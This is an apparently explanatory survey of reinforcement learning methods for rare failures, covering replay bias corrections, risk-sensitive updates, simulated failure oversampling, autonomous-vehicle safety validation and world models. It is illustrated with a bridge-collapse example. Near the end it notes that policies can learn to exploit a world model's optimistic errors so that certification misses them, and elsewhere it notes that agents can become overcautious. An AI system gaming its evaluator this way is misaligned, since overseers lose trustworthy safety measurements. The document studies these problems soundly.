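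*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) separates these two effects. Under prioritised replay, a collapse with a large error makes the agent replay the bridge more often and also makes collapses a larger share of those replays. The paper's method, SAMPLE, keeps only the first effect. It picks a transition by priority, then replaces it with a random one from the buffer that has the same state and action. The agent may still replay the bridge more often after a collapse, but only one in 1,000 of those replays is itself a collapse.

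With a neural network, the first effect can also cause bias. Suppose a network can't distinguish a sound bridge from a weak one that collapses once in 100 crossings, and 90% of the agent's crossings are on the sound one. At r = 100, the sound bridge is worth 1 and the weak one −0.01, so the network's shared estimate is 0.899. If the agent replays both bridges equally often, the estimate drops to 0.495 and the agent avoids both, even though the outcomes for each bridge are in their true proportions. A table would give the right value for both because it has a separate entry for each. A network that can distinguish the bridges can also learn both values, but it may fit one less accurately if the agent rarely replays it.

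Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof tested their method, SAMPLE, on tasks with rare, extreme outcomes. In one, an agent crosses a slippery grid where a move has a 1% chance of going wrong. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal and -300 for falling into a hole. Near the end of training, agents with prioritised replay reached the goal in 62% of tests, compared with 86% for uniform replay and 87% for SAMPLE.

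They also trained agents on five small video games. Each positive reward had a 2% chance of being reduced by 30 points. They raised the other positive rewards slightly to keep the average the same. The table shows the average score over training, measured in the original games.

| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritised replay | SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
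| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Because screens rarely repeat exactly, SAMPLE treated two screens as the same state if a separately trained network compressed them to the same code. The method restored most of what prioritised replay had lost, but it was not clearly better than uniform replay in any game and was worse in Freeway. The researchers chose the learning rates on the original games, so prioritised replay might do better with tuning.

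Full importance weights may be enough in simple cases. In two toy tasks, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof found that setting β to 1 throughout training largely closed the gap between prioritised replay and SAMPLE. Results on the slippery grid varied too much to draw a conclusion. Implementations usually divide each weight by the largest one in the batch, which makes the correction inexact. For example, if a batch contained a single transition, its weight would be 1 whatever the value of β.

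### When the correction hides the danger

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a different correction, LAP, which changes the loss instead of using importance weights. It draws transitions with large errors more often but limits how far each one can move the estimate. In a simulated humanoid robot task, the average score was 6,438 with uniform replay, 5,629 with ordinary prioritised replay and 7,856 with LAP. The researchers attribute the poor result of ordinary prioritised replay to its bias towards outliers. Uniform replay with a loss designed to match LAP's average update did about as well as LAP in the robot tasks, so the gain there came from the loss rather than the priorities.

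This loss lies between one that moves the estimate towards the mean outcome and one that moves it towards the median. That makes learning more robust when large errors are mostly noise, but the median outcome of crossing the bridge is a safe crossing, so the estimate ends up too high. At r = 1,000 and α = 0.6, LAP's estimate for the bridge settles at about 0.94, and the agent crosses even though the true value is −0.001. LAP therefore understates the danger, which ordinary prioritised replay exaggerates when it isn't fully corrected.

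### Replaying the worst outcomes on purpose

A designer could also use the bias deliberately to make an agent cautious. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, analyse a form of Q-learning that updates from the buffer with probability v and from a new real transition otherwise. Let q be the true probability of an outcome after a given state and action, w the probability that the agent replays this transition, and W the total replay probability for all outcomes of that state and action. The agent learns as if the outcome had the probability

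((1 − v)q + vw) / ((1 − v) + vW)

The value estimates provably converge to the correct values for the altered environment if the replay probabilities settle over time, the step sizes shrink in the usual way, and the agent keeps trying every action. The designer's choice of replay probabilities therefore determines which environment the agent learns to act in.

Their safety scheme replays an action more often when its immediate rewards vary more, and it strongly favours that action's lowest-reward outcomes. In the bridge example, only crossing has a variable reward, so the scheme would replay only collapses. With v = 0.5, the agent would learn as if the bridge collapsed 50.05% of the time and would value crossing at about −49.6, almost the same as with half-and-half batches. Even with v = 0.001, the value would be 0.798, just low enough for the agent to take the detour.

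Szlak and Shamir tested the scheme on two small grids, training for 50,000 episodes with v = 0.5:

- **Variable rewards.** Some moves on the shortest path paid 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Ordinary Q-learning took these moves, while the agent with biased replay took a longer path around them.
- **A cliff.** Each move had a 10% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Falling off the cliff cost 12 points. Ordinary Q-learning walked along the edge, while the agent with biased replay stayed further away.

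The paper shows the learned paths but gives no figures for returns or falls, so we can't tell how much reward the agent gave up by being more cautious. The bad outcomes were also common. In the first grid, the risky moves earned 20 points on average, so avoiding them is safer only in that the rewards vary less. The scheme also measures only the variance of the immediate reward, so it would give no extra replay to an action that always earns the same immediate reward but sometimes leads to an accident later.

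### Weighting bad surprises more heavily

Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed a related method in 2002. It multiplies positive temporal-difference errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, without changing replay. With κ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution* (2019) used the method to train a trading agent. It explains that the method approaches a worst-case criterion as κ approaches 1, because the agent ignores outcomes that are better than expected.

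On the bridge, weighting errors this way is equivalent to oversampling. With κ = 0.998, the agent multiplies the error for a safe crossing by 0.002 and the error for a collapse by 1.998. These are the earlier importance weights, swapped between the two outcomes. At r = 100, the estimate settles at −49.5 with this κ and at 0.70 with κ = 0.5. The agent takes the detour when κ is above about 0.33. *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* explains more generally that applying a nonlinear function to the temporal-difference error effectively changes the environment's transition probabilities as well as its rewards.

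The size of this effect depends on the distribution of outcomes. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies a smooth rule of this kind and proves that, when the targets are normally distributed, the estimate settles at the mean plus a fixed multiple of the variance. A negative multiple makes the agent cautious. The bridge's rewards are far from normally distributed, so a designer couldn't rely on that formula to set how cautious the agent is there.

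Szlak and Shamir also ran Mihatsch and Neuneier's method on their grids. It learned the safe path on the first grid but failed on the cliff at every κ they tried between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.01. The agent either walked along the edge or immediately jumped off. They suspect that the spread of errors on the cliff made it hard to balance caution against reward. The method may also fail because it exaggerates every small setback on the way to the goal, until ending the episode by jumping looks better than a long walk. Biased replay can instead concentrate on a few highly variable actions. The comparison covers only two small tasks, both chosen to demonstrate biased replay.

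### When more replay helps, and when prioritising does harm

Replay can help with rare events without changing their frequency. A companion paper, *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021), considers an environment with two parts connected by a single, rarely used link. Movement within each part is predictable, but the best decisions depend on what the other part contains. During training, the agent uses the link only about 1.7 times on average.

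They prove that ordinary Q-learning then has at least a 50% chance of ending with some estimates far from the correct values. This happens because it discards each transition after one update, and a few trips across the link are not enough to spread information about one part through the estimates for the other. If the agent stores its experience and replays it after training, with outcomes at their natural frequencies, its estimates have at least a 50% chance of getting as close to the correct values as desired.

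This is an argument for keeping rare transitions and replaying them many times, but not for oversampling them. It applies when a long road leads to the bridge, because the effect of a collapse has to spread back through many earlier decisions. If whether to cross the bridge is the only choice, no earlier estimates depend on the outcome, so the argument doesn't apply.

Replaying too much can slow convergence because a small buffer may not represent the environment well, and each replay reinforces its errors. In grid-world tests, more replay reduced the real steps an agent needed but increased total updates. Agents that replayed little at first and more later reached the goal more often than agents that replayed at a constant rate, even though both made 250,000 replay updates out of 750,000 in total.

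Prioritising can do harm even when nothing is random. Liu and Zou analysed a game in which an agent moves along a line and its reward depends linearly on its position. The agent has to learn the reward function's slope and intercept. Because recent positions are close together, the agent can reduce its error on them by changing either number, and it sometimes moves one away from its true value, which Liu and Zou call overshooting.

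Replaying the experiences with the largest errors more often made overshooting worse when the memory and the batches were small. With a large memory, this prioritising sped up learning instead. It always helped if the agent already knew the intercept, because every update then moved the slope in the right direction. Importance weights correct a distorted mix of outcomes, which prioritising can't cause in this game because each action has only one outcome. Overshooting delays the agent in reaching the right answer, whereas the uncorrected half-and-half batches on the bridge lead it to a wrong one.

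### Should a designer correct the bias?

The case for correction is strongest when the penalty r already reflects how bad a collapse is, because making collapses look more common then counts the danger twice. At r = 100, half-and-half batches give the bridge the same value as accurate replay with a penalty of about 50,500, which a designer who had chosen 100 carefully would not want.

A designer may have reason to keep the bias if they don't trust the penalty or the observed frequency. Clipping may have shrunk the penalty, or the hazard may be more common in use than in training. The handwritten-digit test in *Prioritized Experience Replay* had a similar mismatch between training and test, and the network did well with no importance correction. If a designer expects the bridge to collapse once in 500 crossings in use, doubling the share of collapses in replay is the right way to prepare the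 agent.

A fixed share of failures makes the agent equally cautious about every hazard, however rare. With half-and-half batches at r = 100, a bridge that collapses once in a million crossings gets the same estimated value as one that collapses once in 1,000, −49.5, although its true value is 0.9999. Mihatsch and Neuneier's weights multiply the odds of a collapse by (1 + κ)/(1 − κ), which is 3 when κ = 0.5. The agent then avoids the bridge that collapses once in 1,000 crossings but still uses the one that collapses once in a million. A multiplier is therefore easier to justify than a fixed share if the designer wants extra caution. The most transparent choice is to correct the replay fully and set the level of caution explicitly, by raising the penalty or tightening the cost budget.

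### Recalibrating a danger classifier

A danger classifier trained on balanced data has the same problem, which is why Lipton and colleagues' fear model scored the bridge at 0.5 instead of 0.001.

Bayes' rule turns such a score back into a probability. If F is the score from balanced training and π is the true share of danger states, then

true odds of danger = F/(1 − F) × π/(1 − π)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With π = 0.001, the scores convert as follows.

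| Score from balanced training | True probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

If a designer sets an agent to stop whenever the risk exceeds 10%, a raw score of 0.9 will stop it even where the real risk is below 1%. This overestimate also makes the fear penalty too strong. With the recalibrated score, the fear factor would have to exceed 99, instead of 0.2, to make the agent avoid the bridge at r = 100.

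For other training mixes, the formula also divides by the odds of danger in the training data. If 80% of the examples are unsafe, as in the batches that Ju and colleagues use, those odds are 4. Leaving aside the other adjustments in their method, a score of 0.8 then means that a state is as dangerous as the average state. A designer can instead apply importance weights while the classifier trains, so that its scores approximate true probabilities without this correction.

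Recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so an agent that only looks for the safest state doesn't need it. It matters when the agent compares a score with a fixed limit, or multiplies it by a penalty and weighs the result against reward. The true share of danger states also changes as the agent improves. If that share falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a risk of 1% instead of 9%, so the designer has to keep estimating the share from recent, unbalanced experience.

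## How can an agent learn from failures it has hardly ever had?

Replay reuses failures that an agent has already had. An agent can replay a single bridge collapse a hundred times without learning how often the bridge collapses or how else it can fail. A simulator can produce new failures far more often than they occur in reality.

Suppose a designer simulates the bridge with r = 1,000 and makes it collapse on half of all crossings. With the same importance weights as in replay, a safe crossing contributes 1.998 to the average and a collapse contributes −2. The expected result is still the true value, −0.001, but the variance falls from about 1,001 to about 4. The agent therefore needs about 400 crossings, instead of about 100,000, to reach a standard error of 0.1.

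The weights are correct only if the designer knows the true hazard probability. If the designer believes that the bridge collapses once in 10,000 crossings, but it really collapses once in 1,000, the weighted average is 0.90 and the agent wrongly crosses. More simulated crossings make this estimate more precise but don't correct the error, because the designer sets how often the simulated bridge collapses. The true probability has to come from another source, such as maintenance records.

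A designer who knows both p and r could calculate the value of the bridge without simulation. Simulation is useful when the damage depends on what happens after the failure. A broken link in a computer network, for example, may have almost no effect or cut off a whole city, depending on how the remaining links carry the traffic.

### How often should the simulator trigger a failure?

The agent also has to learn what happens on ordinary crossings, so making failures as common as possible isn't the best choice. The next table shows how many simulated crossings the agent needs for a standard error of 0.1.

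| Simulated crossings that collapse | Crossings needed, r = 1,000 | Crossings needed, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the true rate) | 100,000 | 1,020 |
| 1% | 10,100 | 120 |
| 10% | 1,110 | 40 |
| 50% | 400 | 120 |
| 99% | 10,100 | 9,900 |

At r = 100, a simulator that collapses the bridge 99% of the time is worse than no oversampling at all.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, developed an algorithm that finds a good rate by itself. It covers events that happen whatever the agent does, such as a gust of wind. The designer knows the true probability p of the event and can set a different probability q in the simulator. The algorithm, REASA, estimates V(s), the expected return from state s under a fixed policy. It starts with q = 0.5 and repeats five steps:

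1. The agent acts, and the simulator triggers the rare event with probability q.
2. The agent computes the weight w, which is p/q if the event happened and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it didn't.
3. It moves V(s) towards w(R + γV(s′)).
4. It updates one of two running averages. T is the average of p(R + γV(s′)) over steps with the event, and U is the average of (1 − p)(R + γV(s′)) over steps without it.
5. It sets q to |T| / (|T| + |U|), within limits that keep both outcomes possible.

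T is the part of the state's value that comes from rare steps and U is the part that comes from ordinary steps, so the simulator triggers the event in proportion to its effect on the value. For a policy that always crosses the bridge, q would settle at 50% when r = 1,000 and at 9% when r = 100. Both are close to the best rates in the table.

Frank and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the correct values under standard conditions. They then tested REASA on small random environments where the rare event had a probability of 0.001 and brought a very large reward. REASA was more accurate than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even when they gave the ordinary method 2,300 steps for every step of REASA, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event.

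The larger test used a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A simple policy built a network with no spare routes, so any broken link cut off some traffic and incurred large penalties. Each link failed about once every four years. REASA settled on a simulated rate of one failure per link every 54 days, about 27 times the true rate. The algorithm's estimate of the policy's value converged quickly, while the ordinary method's estimates varied widely and took much longer to reach the same value. Each episode simulated ten years and required a routing calculation for every day, so faster convergence saved considerable computation.

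REASA estimates how good a policy is but doesn't improve it. It also assumes the agent can't prevent the rare event, but many accidents depend on what the agent does. If a designer made half of all drives end in a crash regardless of the driving, an agent could not learn how to prevent crashes.

### Adapting the conditions while the agent learns

The alternative is to make dangerous conditions more common and let the agent's actions determine whether an accident follows. Ciosek and Whiteson (2017), in *OFFER*, do this with environment variables: features such as wind speed that chance determines in reality but that a designer can set in a simulator. The designer doesn't have to know which conditions are dangerous. After each simulated episode, OFFER makes two updates:

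- **The policy.** OFFER computes the usual policy gradient and multiplies it by the episode's importance weight, which corrects for the difference between simulated and real conditions.
- **The conditions.** OFFER shifts the distribution of the environment variables in the direction that reduces the variance of the policy gradient estimate.

Conditions that lead to large penalties contribute most to that variance, so OFFER tends to produce them more often. It also gives each policy parameter its own step size, because a parameter that matters only in rare episodes may have far larger gradients than the others.

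Ciosek and Whiteson tested OFFER on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times larger. An ordinary policy gradient agent improved on the normal episodes, which made up nearly all its data, but its overall performance hardly changed. OFFER did much better. It raised the share of rare episodes in training to about 80% when the agent could tell the two kinds apart, and to about 90% when it couldn't.

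Those shares are less extreme than they look. The rare episodes are 1% of the total, but their penalties are 1,000 times larger, so they account for about 91% of the expected penalty if the two kinds of episode are otherwise alike. In a second task, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, and a wall was occasionally close enough to hit. OFFER learned to avoid the wall, but the ordinary agent did not.

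OFFER provably converges to a locally optimal policy if the search stays in a well-behaved region around one and the simulator can produce every episode that could really happen. Under these assumptions, poorly chosen simulator conditions slow learning but don't prevent it.

In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018) point out that OFFER needs a full model of the environment's transition probabilities to compute its weights, and that the weights can become unstable if a variable affects more than the starting state. They tested OFFER on a simulated running robot that normally had to reach a speed of 2, but in 2% of episodes had to reach 4 for a large bonus. OFFER learned a policy that ignored the rare episodes.

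Paul and colleagues' own method, FPO, predicts which conditions will lead to the best policy after the next update and simulates those, rather than trying to reduce variance. In one test, a four-legged robot had a 5% chance of damage when its speed exceeded 2. The ordinary agent's performance dropped after about 750 updates, because it had learned to run faster and saw too little damage to learn that the speed wasn't worth the risk. FPO avoided this drop by raising the chance of damage in simulation to around 50%. Agents trained at fixed rates between 30% and 70% learned more slowly at first but ended up with equally good policies, so a designer who knows the hazard may not need an adaptive method.

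### Using weaker agents to find failures

Adapting the conditions requires seeing some failures, but a well-trained agent may produce almost none. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Using this agent alone to learn what causes the falls would have taken far more episodes than training it did.

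A neural network, the failure predictor, is trained on data from earlier in the agent's training, when the agent fell more often. It estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the version of the agent. To find a failure of the final agent, the program draws a set of random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

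The bridge example shows why this can work. Suppose the bridge collapses only in high winds, which blow on 1% of days, and then on one crossing in ten. It still collapses once in 1,000 crossings overall, but a designer who tests only on windy days sees a collapse after ten crossings on average. An early version of the agent that drives too fast might bring the bridge down on half of its windy crossings, so the designer would discover the connection with wind five times sooner.

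Uesato and colleagues compared three ways of choosing test conditions for the humanoid and a simulated racing car. The table shows the expected number of episodes before the first failure for the median of five agents.

| Task | Random conditions | Conditions of past failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | Same as random | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |

The median improvement over random testing was a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

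The middle column shows the limit of relying on recorded failures. One of the five humanoids learned to handle every starting position it had fallen from in training but still fell from others. In the driving task, few of the recorded failures were on tracks that could appear in the test, and the final agent handled all of them.

The predictor can also help to estimate how often an agent fails. The program tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then applies importance weights. The variance is lowest when the program draws conditions x in proportion to

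(natural probability of x) × √f(x)

where f(x) is the true probability of failure. A condition 100 times as dangerous as another should therefore get ten times as many tests relative to its natural frequency. In practice, the predictor's estimate replaces f(x). Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. For driving, it took 750 instead of 11,000.

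The method assumes that old and new versions of the agent fail in related ways. The predictor doesn't have to estimate how much safer the new version is. If each condition's failure probability is its difficulty multiplied by a factor for the agent's overall clumsiness, an error in that factor leaves the ranking of conditions unchanged. But if the new agent falls in situations that the old one handled well, the predictor will direct tests away from those situations, and the estimated failure rate will often be too low. To guard against this, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the number of tests.

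To prevent failures, the researchers suggest adding the ones they find to the agent's training data, but their experiments tested a simpler use, choosing the safest of 50 saved versions of the humanoid. Random testing for 500,000 episodes found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the failure predictor was more than three times as robust as the one chosen with random testing.

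### Training only on the critical steps

Long tasks make importance sampling harder because an episode's weight is the product of the weights for all its steps, and such products vary enormously. Suppose a simulator raises a hazard from 1% to 10% at every step. The average squared weight is 1.09 after one step and about 5,500 after 100 steps, although the average weight is still 1. The estimate then depends on a few episodes with huge weights. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) confirm that adaptive importance sampling scales poorly to long sequences of decisions, so they learn a separate sampling distribution for each state.

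Dense reinforcement learning, the safety-testing method from Liu and Feng's group, changes the traffic only at critical moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) train a neural network to decide when a nearby car should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All other behaviour follows recorded human driving, so the importance weights for those steps are exactly 1.

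The program estimates the probability of a crash within about a second, deletes every step where a crash isn't possible, and joins the remaining critical steps together as training data. The reward at the end of an episode then passes directly to the decisions that could have caused the crash.

The researchers first tested this on a simpler problem, in which eight surrounding cars tried to make the tested car crash. They deleted the uncritical steps, which made up 99.3% of the total. This removed 80.5% of episodes entirely. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on every step made no progress.

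They then trained the network to estimate the crash rate efficiently. In natural traffic on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in six million 400-metre tests. In the trained traffic, it crashed about once in 310. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips, the reduction was about 940-fold.

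Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to measure how often the car crashes, compared with more than 20 million on each for the same precision in natural traffic. That is about 100,000 times fewer tests for measuring crash rates. They left training a better driver on the generated near misses to later work.

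A rising crash rate during training was not a reliable sign of progress. When the researchers collected data with the network's latest policy, crashes became more frequent, but the final estimate of the car's crash rate was too low. They therefore collected all training data with a separate, fixed policy.

### Why focusing on the worst outcomes can hide the good ones

A designer may want an agent to limit its worst losses instead of maximising its average reward. A common objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. For the bridge with r = 100 and α = 5%, the worst 5% of crossings consist of the 0.1% that end in a collapse and another 4.9% that are safe. Their average is

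(0.001 × (−100) + 0.049 × 1) / 0.05 = −1.02

The agent takes the detour, which always pays 0.8, even though crossing is better on average. The designer has chosen this extra caution deliberately.

Agents usually learn this objective by running a batch of episodes and training on the worst few per cent. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this discards 95% to 99% of the data at typical settings, and that the data the agent keeps may still contain no rare failures. A batch of 400 bridge crossings has a 67% chance of containing no collapse, in which case the agent trains on 20 safe crossings.

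The paper calls the second problem blindness to success. In its Guarded Maze, an agent loses one point per step, up to 32 points, and earns 16 for reaching a target. A short path crosses an area where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points from the agent. A longer path avoids the guard. The short path gives a higher average return, but the long path does better in the worst 5% of episodes.

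Early in training, many episodes reach neither the target nor the guard and score −32. If these episodes make up more than 5% of a batch, the worst 5% all have the same return. The training rule multiplies each episode's gradient by the difference between its return and the return at the 5% cut-off. That difference is zero for all of the worst 5%, so the agent learns nothing. In the experiment, the agent trained with the standard method took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%.

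Greenberg and colleagues prove that escaping by luck is very unlikely. Let β be the share of episodes tied at the lowest return and N the number of episodes in a batch. If β is larger than α, the probability that the agent escapes within n updates is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 5%, β = 25% and N = 400, it is below one in ten million even after a million updates.

The CeSoR method changes both what the agent trains on and what the simulator produces. The agent starts by learning from whole batches and gradually narrows its focus to the worst 5%, which it reaches after 80% of training. Meanwhile, the method identifies which conditions lead to the worst returns and has the simulator produce them more often, using importance weights to correct for the oversampling. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the dangerous ones change as the agent improves.

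The agent needed both parts to learn the long path in the maze. With only the gradual focus, it learned from successful episodes but chose the short path because it met the guard too rarely. With only the harder conditions, it still failed to learn from successful episodes.

In a driving task, the agent followed an erratic car that braked hard in about 4% of episodes. CeSoR reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse on this measure than an agent that maximised its average return. In a third task, an agent rented servers to handle user requests. The standard method kept eight servers running constantly, an expensive form of over-avoidance, while CeSoR normally ran five and added more when demand peaked.

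CeSoR needs a simulator, or at least some control over the training conditions. The researchers limited the importance weights to between 0.2 and 5 for numerical stability, which would be a mistake in the bridge example. If the simulator made the bridge collapse half the time, each collapse would get a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.002 and so count 100 times too much in training.

### Do generated failures carry over to real systems?

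All these methods need a simulator that engineers have programmed. Much recent work in robotics instead uses world models, neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what will happen after an action, often as video. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) trains robot policies inside such a model so that they can fail without damaging anything. Although the researchers fine-tuned the model only on successful demonstrations, it generated plausible failures, such as a robot stopping short of its target.

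Other projects show the model real or simulated failures first. *FailureGen* (2026) adapts a world model using both successful and failed runs. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects failures from random disturbances in a simulator and, like Uesato and colleagues, from earlier versions of the policy. The disturbances produce crude mistakes, such as knocking over objects, and the earlier versions produce near successes, such as releasing an object slightly too soon.

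Some unsafe behaviour found this way also occurs in reality. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers edited hazards into images of a robot's surroundings and used a video model to predict what the robot would do. In one prediction, the robot was told to grab a block quickly and touched a person's hand. The researchers then rebuilt such scenes with real props and saw the unsafe behaviour that the model had predicted. *RedVLA* (2026) reports a similar result for real robot arms that completed three ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time. When researchers placed a knife on the target object or cups in the arm's path, the arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

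World models can also predict average performance well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used one to predict the success rates of six robot policies, each over 90 sessions, and the predictions correlated with the real rates at 0.983. This is encouraging for comparing policies, but it is weak evidence about rare accidents, because a failure that happens once in 1,000 sessions has only a 9% chance of appearing in 90.

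The details of failures are harder to predict. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models on tasks in simulation and with a real humanoid robot. It found substantial gaps in how well they reproduced how and at what stage policies fail, and which small changes in a scene turn success into failure. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that world models wrongly predicted success for actions that fail in reality. Training on failures helped, but what the models learned from some kinds of failure carried over only partly to others. A lower rate of these errors can also be misleading, because a model can achieve it by predicting less success for good actions too. An agent trained in such a model could become overcautious.

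Simulated failures can also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that real drivers usually notice a danger and react before a crash, while simulated crashes often leave out this reaction and are too aggressive. A car trained on them might learn to escape drivers who never brake, and get less practice with those who brake too late. The paper's simulator, CrashSim, uses records of real crashes to guide how simulated drivers behave.

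Most evidence that training gains carry over to the real world concerns ordinary skills. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes LUMOS, a system that practised tasks inside a world model and then performed them on a real robot without further tuning. Showing that training on generated failures makes a 1-in-1,000 accident less frequent would require thousands of real trials with and without that training.

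### Failures the simulator does not contain

Oversampling can't reveal a failure that has zero probability in the simulator. Suppose engineers model the effect of wind on the bridge but overlook corrosion, and each causes a collapse once in 1,000 crossings. At r = 100, the bridge is worth 0.899 in the simulator, so the agent crosses. The real bridge collapses about twice as often and is worth 0.798, slightly less than the detour, so crossing is the wrong choice however precise the simulated estimate is.

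The same limit applies to the crash rates that Feng and colleagues measured. Their estimates agree with what their model of natural traffic would give after many more tests, but that model covers only other vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving out factors such as the weather. Liu and Feng note that errors in modelling other drivers also create a gap between simulation and reality, and that small errors matter when the behaviour is rare. If drivers make a dangerous move once in a million opportunities, a model that is off by one in a million could double the simulated risk or remove it.

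Training can make a model's prediction errors worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. An agent that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome tends to find the places where the model's predictions are too optimistic, just as picking the lowest of several cost estimates favours estimates that are too low. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* therefore warns against using the same model to train a policy and to certify it, since the policy may have learned to exploit the errors that the test should detect.

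Real trials are still needed to find what the simulator leaves out. The Gemini researchers recommend combining large-scale simulated testing with careful, small-scale tests on hardware. Small tests can expose common errors in a simulator, but 100 real crossings would fail to reveal the corrosion 90% of the time. Ruling out a hazard of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 crossings without a collapse. Once engineers know about the corrosion, they can simulate it at any frequency, but they still have to estimate its true probability from real bridges.
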